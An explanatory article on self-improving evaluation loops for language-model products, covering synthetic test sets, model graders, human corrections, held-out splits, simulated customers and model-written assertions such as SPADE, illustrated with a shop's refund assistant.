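# Self-improving evaluation loops for systems built on language models: generated tests, generated checks, human correction and their risks

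## What a self-improving evaluation loop is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write text in reply to text. Companies build many products on these models, including assistants that answer customers, tools that summarise records and agents that carry out tasks in other software. The team behind such a product runs an evaluation loop when it repeatedly tests the product, grades the outputs and makes changes. The loop is called "self-improving" when language models do much of this work by writing the test questions, proposing the criteria and grading the answers. People correct some of the grades, and the corrections are used to revise the prompts, which are the written instructions given to each model. A score that rises from one round to the next does not necessarily mean that the product has become better for its users, and most of the problems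 with these loops come from that gap.

### Why these products are hard to test

A programmer testing a tax calculator can compare its output with a known correct number, but a customer's question about a refund has hundreds of acceptable replies, all worded differently. Older measures of text quality count the words that a reply shares with a reference text. They do badly here because two sentences can share nearly every word and mean opposite things, as "you can return sale items" and "you cannot return sale items" do. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a review of some two dozen papers, finds that such measures have become less able to separate good replies from bad as models take on longer and more open-ended tasks.

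A test can fail a reply that is better than the one its writer expected. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test recorded a failure, although the loophole would have given the customer a better result than the expected solution.

The same model can also answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 98%. The 98% figure is useful to a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but a shop whose customers each get one reply needs the consistency that the 42% figure measures.

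### The parts, and one pass through them

A shop, for example, puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about refunds. The shop refunds unused goods within 30 days of delivery. It exchanges sale items but does not refund them. The assistant only answers questions and cannot pay anyone. The shop wants every reply to state the 30-day limit and promise nothing that policy forbids.

| Part | What it is | In the refund assistant |
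|---|---|---|
| System under test | The prompt, model and surrounding code whose outputs the team evaluates | The assistant's instructions, the model behind it and the code that supplies the policy |
| Synthetic test set | Test inputs that a model wrote, in place of inputs from users | 200 customer questions |
| Criterion | A statement in words of one property that an output should have | "States the 30-day limit"; "promises nothing that policy forbids" |
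| Code check | A pass/fail test of one criterion that ordinary code computes | A search of the reply for "30 days" or "30-day" |
| Model grader | A language model with a prompt to grade outputs | A model that receives the policy, the question and the reply, and returns pass or fail on the second criterion |
| Correction | A person's change to a grade, often with a written reason | The support manager turns a pass into a fail |
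| Optimizer | The person or program that proposes changes and keeps those that score better | An engineer, or another model, that rewrites the assistant's instructions |

A rubric is the full set of criteria. An assertion is an executable pass/fail test of one criterion, run by code or a grading prompt. Model graders are also called LLM judges, verifiers or evaluators.

Code checks are fast, cheap and give the same result every time, but they are brittle. The search for "30 days" fails a good reply that says "thirty days". No search could list all the ways of making a promise, so the other criterion needs a model grader, which takes more work to keep accurate. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, say such a grader needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, and they advise teams to start with code wherever it is sufficient.

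In one pass (the figures are invented), a model first writes the 200 questions. Husain and Shankar warn that simply asking for test queries yields generic, repetitive ones. They recommend choosing a few dimensions along which customers differ, combining the values, and having the model turn each combination into a question. The shop might use the kind of item (full price or sale), the time since delivery (five days, 29 days or six weeks) and the customer's mood (calm or angry). That makes twelve combinations, with about 17 questions for each. For example, "Sale, five days, angry" becomes "I got these boots in your clearance on Monday and they pinch. Refund me today."

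The assistant answers all 200 questions and the team stores the replies. Of these, 160 pass the code check, 170 pass the model grader and 130 pass both, so the score is 65%.

Next the support manager reads forty of the graded replies and disagrees with a few grades. The grader had passed a reply telling the owner of the boots that sale items are not normally refundable, "but I'm sure we can sort something out". The manager changes the grade to a fail and notes that the customer will take this as a yes. The grader had failed a different reply, which offered to exchange a sale item. Policy allows this, so the manager changes that grade to a pass.

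The optimizer analyzes the failures and identifies a pattern: the assistant tends to leave out the 30-day limit when the customer hasn't asked about time. It adds a line to the assistant's instructions to always state the limit. Someone adds the manager's corrections to the grader's prompt as examples. The team then reruns the questions and keeps the changes if the score goes up.

An assistant that can pay refunds would need more than this, because its reply can announce a refund that was never made. In a similar example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the shop's records to see whether the refund went through, and the log of the agent's actions to see whether it verified the customer's identity. A model grader assesses qualities such as empathy.

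### Two loops that look like one

The two changes at the end of that pass belong to different loops. One loop changes the system under test, in this case by adding a line to the assistant's instructions. It keeps the grader fixed and succeeds when the grade rises. The other loop changes the grader, in this case by correcting its prompt. It keeps the replies fixed and succeeds when the grader agrees more closely with the reference labels, which are a person's grades that the team treats as correct. Husain and Shankar measure that agreement by the share of good outputs that the grader passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails.

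A better grader can lower the assistant's score without anything having gone wrong. For example, more replies fail once the grader has learned from the manager that "we can sort something out" counts as a promise.

Each loop relies on the other one standing still. Suppose the team makes both changes on the same day and the count of passing replies goes from 130 to 160. It looks like a big improvement to the assistant. But the team still has the old replies, so it can grade them again with the new grader, and it can grade the new replies with the old one:

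| Replies passing, of 200 | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 130 | 152 |
| New instructions | 138 | 160 |

Of the 30 extra passes, 22 come from a more lenient grader, since most of the manager's corrections changed a fail to a pass for replies that offered an exchange. The other eight came with the new instructions but could be due to chance. If each reply passed independently with a probability of 65%, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of about seven, so rerunning the unchanged assistant could produce eight more.

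Regrading old replies whenever the grader changes keeps the scores comparable, but the manager's corrections still cover only replies from the old assistant. Under its new instruction to state the limit every time, the assistant may start telling customers who bought clearance boots that they have 30 days to return them for a refund. Such a reply passes the code check but makes the kind of promise that the policy forbids. The forty replies that the manager read may not have included one like it, in which case nobody knows how the grader handles them.

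### Training items, selection set, held-out set

So far the shop has used all 200 questions for everything. This is a mistake because an optimizer that reads question 17 can add a line to the prompt that helps with only that question. The usual remedy is to split the questions before the loop starts, say into sets of 100, 50 and 50.

The first 100 questions are training items. The optimizer may use these questions, the replies and the grades in any way. If it proposes five candidate prompts, the team runs each on the next 50 questions, the selection set, and keeps the one with the best score. The last 50 are the held-out set, which nobody uses to propose, choose or tune anything. At the end, the team runs the chosen prompt on them and reports the score.

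The selection score is the highest of five noisy scores, so it probably reflects some luck. It is better to report the score on the held-out questions, which played no part in the selection. Those questions stay useful only as long as no one acts on the results. If a team dislikes its held-out result, changes the prompt and tries again, it has turned the held-out set into a second selection set.

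The loop that changes the grader needs its own split between training and test data. Human corrections placed in the grader's prompt serve as training examples, so its agreement with people on those same replies is very weak evidence that it grades well. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend measuring agreement on a held-out set of labelled outputs.

One model generated all 200 questions from twelve combinations, so the held-out score applies to similar questions but perhaps not to those customers type.

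### Where the loop came from

Testing language software by its behaviour predates the current products. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking inside it. In its method, CheckList, the tester lists capabilities, such as handling negation or typos, and tests each in up to three ways: simple cases with known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. The method exposed plain failures in mature products. Commercial sentiment classifiers (programs that label text as positive, negative or neutral) from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A language model was already used in a small way, to suggest words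 for the blanks in sentence templates, and the tester sorted the suggestions.

Two years later, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presented AdaTest, a tool in which a language model writes whole tests. The model reads a handful of existing tests and proposes dozens more. AdaTest runs them all and shows the user the few most likely to be real failures, and the tests the user accepts shape the next round of proposals. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The user then fixes the tested model, typically by training it on the failed tests, and starts again. Retesting matters because a repair can cause new failures. After one repair, a classifier that had wrongly labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative began to label strongly negative ones as neutral. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledged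 that tests used for a repair are no longer valid as tests, but this loss was acceptable because new tests took so little effort to produce.

The remaining parts arrived in 2024, when *SPADE* (2024) used a model to write assertions and EvalGen combined model-written criteria with grades from people. That June, Chase (2024) announced in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* that LangSmith, a commercial testing tool, would store users' corrections to a model grader and add them to the grader's prompt as examples. Chase called the result "self-improving" evaluation and credited the EvalGen paper as part of the motivation. This loop changes only the grader, not the system under test.

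### How common such loops are

The parts of the loop are common, but surveys have not measured how common the whole loop is. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Among the 31 with a system in production or in a pilot who answered the question, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a model grader and 42% used rule-based checks. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 practitioners, of whom 61% relied on manual review or "vibe checks", 41% used a model grader, 27% kept a fixed test set and 11% had no formal process. LangChain, which sells LangSmith, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, and 52% reported running evaluations on test sets. The one figure for generated test data is rough and comes from an investor's page, which reports that 65% of the builders in the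 *AI Builders Survey 2025* (2025) used synthetic data for evaluations. All of these samples are self-selected and probably lean towards teams interested in the subject.

Few deployed systems include the automatic optimizer part of the loop. Pan and colleagues have an answer for 53 deployed systems, of which only 9% used an optimizer to construct prompts. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, one had explored the idea. Those teams wanted methods that they could control and interpret. Fifteen of them had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs), so an optimizer would have had little to work with. These figures date from 2025 and the share may well have grown since, but in Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the write-up of the survey that Yaron presented, most respondents still adapted their models' behaviour by updating prompts.

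## Synthetic test sets: valid, hard and representative are different things

The refund assistant scored 65% on 200 questions that a model wrote. How much we can learn about the assistant from this score depends on whether the questions are valid, hard and representative.

A test item is valid if the question makes sense, tests what its writer intended and comes with a correct expected result. If a shop's policy doesn't cover a question, for example, the expected result is that the assistant admits it doesn't know. An item is hard if the systems under test often fail it, so a hard item can become easy when a better model comes out. A test set as a whole is representative if its questions match those of real users in wording and subject, and each subject comes up about as often as in real use.

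A test set can be valid, hard or representative without being the other two. If a model rewords "How long do I have to return unused full-price goods?" in 200 ways, every item is valid, but the assistant passes them all and customers ask about many other things. A set of 200 puzzles about orders that arrive in two parcels 31 days apart is hard, and the assistant fails most of them. But the policy doesn't cover such orders, so the expected answers are guesses and the failures provide no information about the assistant. The shop could also copy 200 messages from its inbox and have a model write an answer key that accepts any reply mentioning the 30-day limit. The questions are representative, but the key is wrong for sale items, and the assistant passes nearly every item, even when it promises refunds it shouldn't.

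Invalid test items can easily be mistaken for hard ones. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write test sets in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and had a panel of models answer them. The models that wrote more invalid items also tended to write items that were worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62, though across only six item-writing models). Zheng and colleagues suspect that many of the sets that looked hard were really ambiguous or wrong.

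### How models write test cases

In 2022, Perez and colleagues had models write whole test sets about the behaviour of other models. The methods have since become more structured.

The simplest way to generate test items is to show a model some existing examples and ask for more, as AdaTest did. Zheng and colleagues instead hide the examples from the model that writes the new items, to keep it from copying them. Their pipeline first condenses the examples into a "domain card" of subtopics, terms and constraints. The model then writes items to meet quotas for subtopic, format and difficulty, and after each batch the pipeline counts what is missing and asks for it. For example, a shop with thirty old emails could make a card listing sale items, late parcels and exchanges, and ask for twenty questions on each.

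The shop generated its own 200 questions by combining values from several dimensions. Husain and Shankar advise starting with guesses about where the product fails and choosing dimensions that target those failures. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, has a model propose more and uses a separate prompt to turn them into questions. Using every possible combination guarantees that rare ones appear, but someone has to filter out impossible ones, such as a customer who has already worn boots that haven't arrived. Letting a model pick the combinations produces fewer impossible ones but misses rare cases. Either way, "sale, six weeks, angry" gets as many questions as "full price, five days, calm", regardless of how often each appears in the shop's inbox.

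Documents are another source of questions. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a pipeline that splits a document into sections and has a model list the topics in each. For each topic, the model writes one question, the correct answer and a justification of that answer. The justification is meant to guard against errors and does not appear in the test.

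*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) adds a likely type of user for each question and requires the model to quote the passages that support the answer. Ordinary code then checks that each quote occurs in the source. The method also produces questions that the assistant should not answer as posed, by making one change to a question that has passed the checks. For example, removing "full-price" from "Can I get a refund on full-price boots that came five days ago?" leaves the question underspecified, and the assistant should ask whether the boots were on sale. Adding "since you refund sale items too" instead gives the question a false premise, which the assistant should correct. One model confirms that the intended flaw is there, and another tries to answer the question anyway. The question stays only if the second model cannot answer it.

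Single questions cannot test whether the assistant asks for missing details and uses them properly. To test this, a team can give a model a goal and some facts and have it play the customer, one message at a time, until it meets the goal or reaches a turn limit. The goals can come from company policies, as in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). For example, a simulated customer might want a refund on sale boots and accept an exchange only after the assistant refuses the refund.

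A model can also write bad replies to test the grader. It takes a good reply and inserts a known fault, such as the promise "I'm sure we can sort something out". The team then knows, without asking the support manager, that the grader should fail the reply. But inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a grader that catches every inserted promise may still miss those the assistant makes by itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how well model graders handled synthetic solutions to mathematics problems and real students' work, and found a substantial gap.

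### Filtering and human review

Generated questions need checking, usually by generating more than are needed and discarding the bad ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to remake two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests counting, arithmetic and comparison over a passage. The early prompts they wrote from scratch produced valid questions 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. They then generated eight questions per passage, ran each through a series of filters, each a separate model call, and kept the first that passed them all. This filtering and further changes to the prompts raised validity to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP.

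The DROP figure was 100% on the 16 examples used to choose the prompt but 88.7% on a fresh sample of 100, so 16 examples are too few to judge a generator.

Errors that survive the filters limit the score a correct assistant can get. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 generated questions by hand and found that 111 had a fully correct question and answer. At that rate, 15 of the shop's 200 items would be faulty. If the answer keys for those 15 were wrong, a perfect assistant would score 92.5%, and an optimizer that pushed the score higher would be training the assistant to give wrong answers.

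Filters can remove hard questions along with bad ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes ARES, a testing framework that keeps a question only if searching with it finds the passage it came from. This discards nonsense, but also every good question on which that kind of search fails. Gill and colleagues say that their own filters and step-by-step prompts may have made the questions easier as well as more valid. A person can tell whether a filter is removing good, hard questions by reading a sample of those it rejects.

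### Comparisons with tests that people wrote

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only the generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. They tested five models on the human-written and generated versions. The CondaQA figures below are accuracy, and the DROP figures measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one.

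| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier in every case. On DROP, the models scored 17 to 24 points higher on them, and the models' ranking did not change. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 14 points, and GPT-4o went from last to first. A stricter measure, which requires correct answers on four versions of the same passage, produced exceptions: Llama did worse on the generated CondaQA set. The samples were small, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. NLP researchers who compared the two kinds of question side by side often judged that the generated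 ones followed the guidelines better, so a reviewer who checked only for validity would not have noticed that they were easier.

Van Elburg and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages in a collection of documents and a model uses them to write an answer. They used four collections, two public and two from the software company Pega, with about 100 human questions and 100 generated ones for each. The human questions were often vague, like "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", whose answer depends on the year. A generated question from the same collection asked which award a named actor won at a named festival in 2009. Systems consistently did worse on the human questions.

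Whether the generated questions ranked the systems correctly depended on how the systems differed. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order to −1 if every pair is reversed. When the systems differed only in how many passages they retrieved and how strictly they filtered them, τ averaged 0.67 to 0.84 on three of the measures that compare answers with a reference. When they differed in the model that wrote the answer, agreement was inconsistent and sometimes negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the simpler questions matter more when answers vary in style, and that questions written by GPT-4o may favour GPT-4o. These figures are rough because each ranking had only four or five systems, so swapping one pair changes τ a lot.

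Even for retrieval, τ averaged only 0.08 on one measure, how well the search ranks relevant passages. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, while human questions often needed more. A team that used the generated set to decide whether one passage is enough could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Which model writes the test also matters. Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that already had human questions, and had thirteen models write tests from the passages. They used Spearman's correlation to measure agreement; it also runs from −1 to 1 but compares only the order of the scores. Multiple-choice questions by Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.923, those by GPT-4.1 mini 0.753 and those by the small Llama 3.2 3B only 0.253. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%, which made the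 models hard to rank.

A stronger model does not guarantee a better test set either. GPT-4.1 reached 0.797, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 0.890, and Zheng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well a model answers questions and how well it designs tests. Llama 4 Maverick's top result calls for some caution because the same model had rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, though Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting changed little.

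Generated tests can be harder than human ones if someone designs them to be. On RepLiQA, a collection of invented documents, Sharma and colleagues found that every system in their panel retrieved all the required documents for 91% of the human questions but only 12% of their generated ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because each human question has one supporting passage, while many generated ones need several. But the generated questions also separated weaker from stronger models more reliably, which random noise would not do.

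Models can imitate vague queries too. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) prompted models to write like people who half remember a film or a landmark. Most search methods performed similarly on these queries and the official ones, though one did clearly better on the official ones. The researchers knew in advance what kind of vagueness to imitate and had real queries for comparison, which a team without users does not.

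None of this makes a test set representative. The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), which tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty. The researchers generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 real ones by asking students what they had recently needed to know.

| | Generated | Students' |
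|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Questions about the class schedule | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page holds the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five results (best system on the generated set) | 90% | 53% |

A typical student question was "Timetable?". Nearly half of the students' questions needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to one page, so the chatbot should have declined, asked for more detail or passed the student to a person. The generated set contained no such questions. A larger generated set would not have helped, because random samples of 165 generated questions gave almost the same score as all 1,851.

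Kucia and Gawlik also say that the ranking inverted, because the system that led on generated questions came second on real ones. The scores on the 165 real questions were 54.5% and 52.7%, a difference of three questions, so it is fairer to call this a tie. But a slower search method had a clear advantage on the generated set, and that advantage disappeared on the students' questions. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%. The survey has its own bias, since people may write less in a form than they would to a chatbot.

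### Right order, wrong failure rate

A system's overall failure rate on a test set is a weighted average, the sum of *w*ₖ*f*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the share of questions that are of type *k* and *f*ₖ is the fraction of those that the system fails. The weights can be wrong in a synthetic set, and if its questions are too easy within each type, the measured *f*ₖ will also be too low.

Suppose that 90% of the shop's generated questions state all the relevant facts and 10% are vague, while among real customers only 40% state the facts and 60% are vague. The shop compares three versions of the assistant's instructions (the figures are invented):

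| Instructions | Fails on clear questions | Fails on vague questions | Fails on generated set | Fails with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 13% | 28% |
| C | 2% | 50% | 6.8% | 30.8% |

A does better than B on both clear and vague questions, so it ranks higher however the two types are weighted. The generated set ranks A and B correctly, but it gives A a failure rate of 7.5%, while 20% of customers get a bad reply. C does better than A on clear questions and worse on vague ones, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights. C ranks first on the generated set but would rank last if the weights matched what customers ask.

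This may help explain the mixed results of the comparisons. A system that retrieves more passages tends to do better on most kinds of question, so it stays ahead when the mix of questions changes. Models that write answers have different strengths, so their ranking depends more on the mix.

It also shows why a high correlation with a human test is weak evidence about failure rates. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every model scored exactly 20 points higher on the synthetic test. Majurski and Matuszek also report Pearson's correlation and treat it as a check on absolute performance.

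The shop can estimate the real mix of emails by sorting a few hundred old ones by type, without grading any replies, and then reweight its results to match. Reweighting doesn't help with subjects missing from the generated set, or with generated questions that are easier than real ones of the same type.

### Simulated customers

Conversations with simulated users have the same problem, and researchers have compared these users directly with people. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a model plays an airline or retail customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people, who played the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

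The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave their name, email address and order number at once, so the conversations didn't test whether the agent would ask for a missing order number. A real person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

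*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 16 other areas, from travel planning to health. It compared conversations from seven simulators with about 1,000 real ones. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also gave much more praise. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closer to real users on most measures.

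Zhou and colleagues got a worse result from UserLM. It scored 62 out of 100 on their index of similarity to people, below most of the general-purpose models, the best of which scored 76. People compared with other people scored 93. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, apparently because it was poor at sticking to a complicated role. Learning how people write doesn't seem to be enough for a model to play a particular customer with a particular problem.

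The choice of simulator can affect an agent's measured success rate as much as a change to the product can. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), *Lost in Simulation*, the success rate of one unchanged agent on retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* also tested the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 31% of Americans on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator. Some of this is to be expected by chance, because there were three tasks at each level and the agent may have failed a task in all five simulated runs through bad luck.

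The differences between groups of speakers are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were off by about 12 points on average for the first group and 20 for the second. A shop that tests only with simulated customers would not see that its agent serves some customers worse.

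Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people to check that the ranking holds.

### The case for synthetic tests

Teams most often generate tests because a new product has no users. Generated tests are useful then, but they needn't be the only ones, because a team can collect real questions before launch. Kucia and Gawlik collected 322 from 89 students this way, and they recommend that other teams gather 50 to 100. The shop can get real questions even more easily from its old emails.

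A stronger argument for generating tests is that they can cover rare failures. A month of emails might not include a single customer who insists that sale items are refundable, but a model can write fifty such emails in a minute. Generated questions can also cover documents that existing tests miss. On the five collections that Sharma and colleagues used, the existing test sets left 31% to 59% of topic clusters without a question, while theirs left at most 18%. But they count an even spread across types of user as a merit, and real demand is uneven, so their sets are better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often customers meet them. Generation also works only for failures that a person or a model has already identified as possible. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on it for specialised documents such as medical records, for dialects, and for groups that models have little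 information about. Seshadri and colleagues' results support the warning about dialects.

Privacy is another reason to use synthetic tests, since an invented customer has no personal data to leak. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a company could generate tests from a domain card without showing its confidential documents to the model that writes them. But they worked with public material and did not test whether the card itself could reveal confidential details.

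Finally, generated questions are cheap. According to Sharma and colleagues, the human-made retrieval benchmark ViDoRe V3 took 12,000 hours of annotation, whereas an average run with Majurski and Matuszek's most expensive model cost about $16, including the evaluation. Checking the questions costs more. Gill and colleagues read 421 questions and 926 edited passages by hand while developing their prompts, then paid annotators $1,744 for answers. Even if the shop generates a thousand more questions by the afternoon, the support manager will have time to read only forty.

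## Criteria and checks written by a model

The support manager doesn't have time to read every reply, so the rest need automatic checks. A model can also write these checks. It can propose criteria in words, write the code or grading prompts that check replies against them, and even set up a whole evaluation. It is much easier to find out whether such checks run than whether they test the right things.

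### One criterion, two assertions

A team cannot run a criterion such as "the reply states the 30-day limit" on 200 replies until someone turns it into an assertion. Written as code, this criterion might become:

```python
import re

def states_limit(reply):
    return bool(re.search(r"\b30[- ]days?\b", reply))
```

Written as a grading prompt, it might become:

> Here is a shop assistant's reply to a customer. Does it tell the customer that unused goods must be returned within 30 days of delivery? Any wording is fine. Give a one-sentence reason, then answer PASS or FAIL.

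| Reply | Code | Grading prompt, if the model reads the reply correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days from delivery to return them unused." | Pass | Pass |
| "You have thirty days from delivery to return them unused." | Fail | Pass |
| "The money can take 30 days to reach your account." | Pass | Fail |

The code wrongly fails "thirty days" and wrongly passes the third reply. The grading prompt can get all three right, but the model behind it will sometimes misread a reply, and nobody can tell from the prompt when that will happen. A team that runs both has to decide which one counts when they disagree.

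A rubric combines many criteria into one score. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give each criterion *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and have a model grade each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the others. If all the weights are positive, the score is Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

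Suppose the shop gives a weight of 5 to "promises nothing that policy forbids", 3 to stating the 30-day limit, and 1 each to politeness and correct spelling. A polite, correctly spelled reply that states the limit but promises a forbidden refund scores 5 out of 10. If a model then adds five criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the reply meets them all, the score rises to 10 out of 15, although the reply is no better.

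Teams usually require a reply to pass every assertion, so one that makes a forbidden promise always fails. But each new assertion is another way for a good reply to fail, so a long list of generated assertions can do more harm than good.

### SPADE: assertions from the history of a prompt

When developers see a bad output, they often add a line to the prompt to prevent it, so the prompt's history is a record of what went wrong. *SPADE* illustrates this with a prompt for film recommendations. The third version added a request for a "concise" note, the fourth added a limit of 100 words, and the seventh ruled out any mention of the user's race or other sensitive attributes. Models sometimes ignore such instructions, so it is worth checking outputs against each one.

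SPADE's categories of prompt edits come from a study of the prompt histories of 19 products built by LangChain users. They include instructions to include something, leave something out or keep to a set number. For each edit, SPADE asks GPT-4 for written criteria that fit these categories, then asks it to turn them into Python functions, some of which put a yes-or-no question to a model. A vague criterion can produce several functions. For "concise", one might count sentences, another words, and a third might ask a model whether the reply is concise.

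SPADE examines every edit to a prompt because GPT-4 tended to miss requirements when given only the whole prompt. Developers also delete instructions to make prompts cheaper to run, so the final prompt can omit behaviour they still expect.

This produced an average of 46 candidate assertions for each of the nine products in the evaluation. Many were redundant. For a tool that summarises lectures, ten assertions checked for the lecture's central thesis. Others were wrong. In an early public version, for example, GPT-4 implemented "avoid unrelated ideas" by searching the output for phrases such as "unrelated". Every output failed when the researchers kept all the candidates.

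### Coverage and false failure rate

To choose among the candidates, SPADE needs some outputs that a person has labelled good or bad. A set of assertions fails an output if at least one assertion in the set does. Two numbers then describe the set:

- coverage = bad outputs that the set fails ÷ all bad outputs
- false failure rate = good outputs that the set fails ÷ all good outputs

The best set would have a coverage of 1 and a false failure rate of 0. SPADE looks for the smallest set that comes close enough. It does this with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if SPADE keeps assertion *j* and 0 if it doesn't:

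minimise Σ*x*ⱼ, subject to coverage ≥ α and false failure rate ≤ τ

The developer sets α and τ. The evaluation used 0.6 and 0.25.

Suppose the support manager labels 20 replies, 8 bad and 12 good, and a model has written two assertions:

| Assertions kept | Bad replies failed, of 8 | Good replies failed, of 12 | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
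| A and B | 6 to 8 | 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 |

Adding B to A adds no false failures, but how much it helps depends on which replies B fails. If B fails the two bad replies that A misses, the pair catches all eight, but if B's four are all among A's six, the pair catches no more than A alone.

With SPADE's settings, the program keeps only A, which meets both limits. It leaves out B, even if B would catch the other two bad replies, because it looks for the smallest set that meets the limits. If the shop raises α to 0.9, it needs both assertions, and B must catch both of the bad replies that A misses. If the shop instead lowers τ to 0.1, it can't use A, and B alone doesn't reach a coverage of 0.6, so no set qualifies. The shop then has to accept more false failures or less coverage, or get better assertions.

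These rates are rough because there are so few replies. An assertion that wrongly fails one good reply in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve (0.8¹²), so B may wrongly fail good replies even though it failed none here.

Checking assertions one at a time isn't enough, because the false failure rate of a set of assertions can be as high as the sum of its members' rates. For a product that suggests outfits, 67 assertions each had a false failure rate of 25% or less, but together they failed 88% of the good outputs.

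### Subsumption, for failures missing from the sample

The smallest set has a serious weakness because it can miss failures that don't appear in the labelled examples. If none of the labelled film recommendations is over 200 words, an assertion that enforces a 200-word limit catches nothing, so the program drops it. A 500-word recommendation could then pass once the product is in use.

SPADE uses subsumption to identify redundant assertions. A set of assertions subsumes another assertion if it catches every failure the other would catch. For example, a check that an output is a list of at least two items in JSON, a common data format, subsumes a check that the output is a JSON list. The second version of the program minimises the number of assertions it keeps plus the number it drops that the kept ones don't subsume. Dropping a redundant assertion therefore lowers the total, but dropping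 one that might catch new failures doesn't change it. GPT-4 decides which assertions subsume which. Two of the researchers checked its answers and found that an average of 82% were correct, but they didn't measure how many cases it had missed.

The evaluation used about 75 labelled outputs for each of the nine products. On average, the results were:

| How SPADE chose | Assertions kept | Coverage | False failure rate |
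|---|---|---|---|
| Every assertion within the 25% limit on its own | 26 | almost 100% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 2 | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set, allowing for subsumption | 19 | 93% | 10% |

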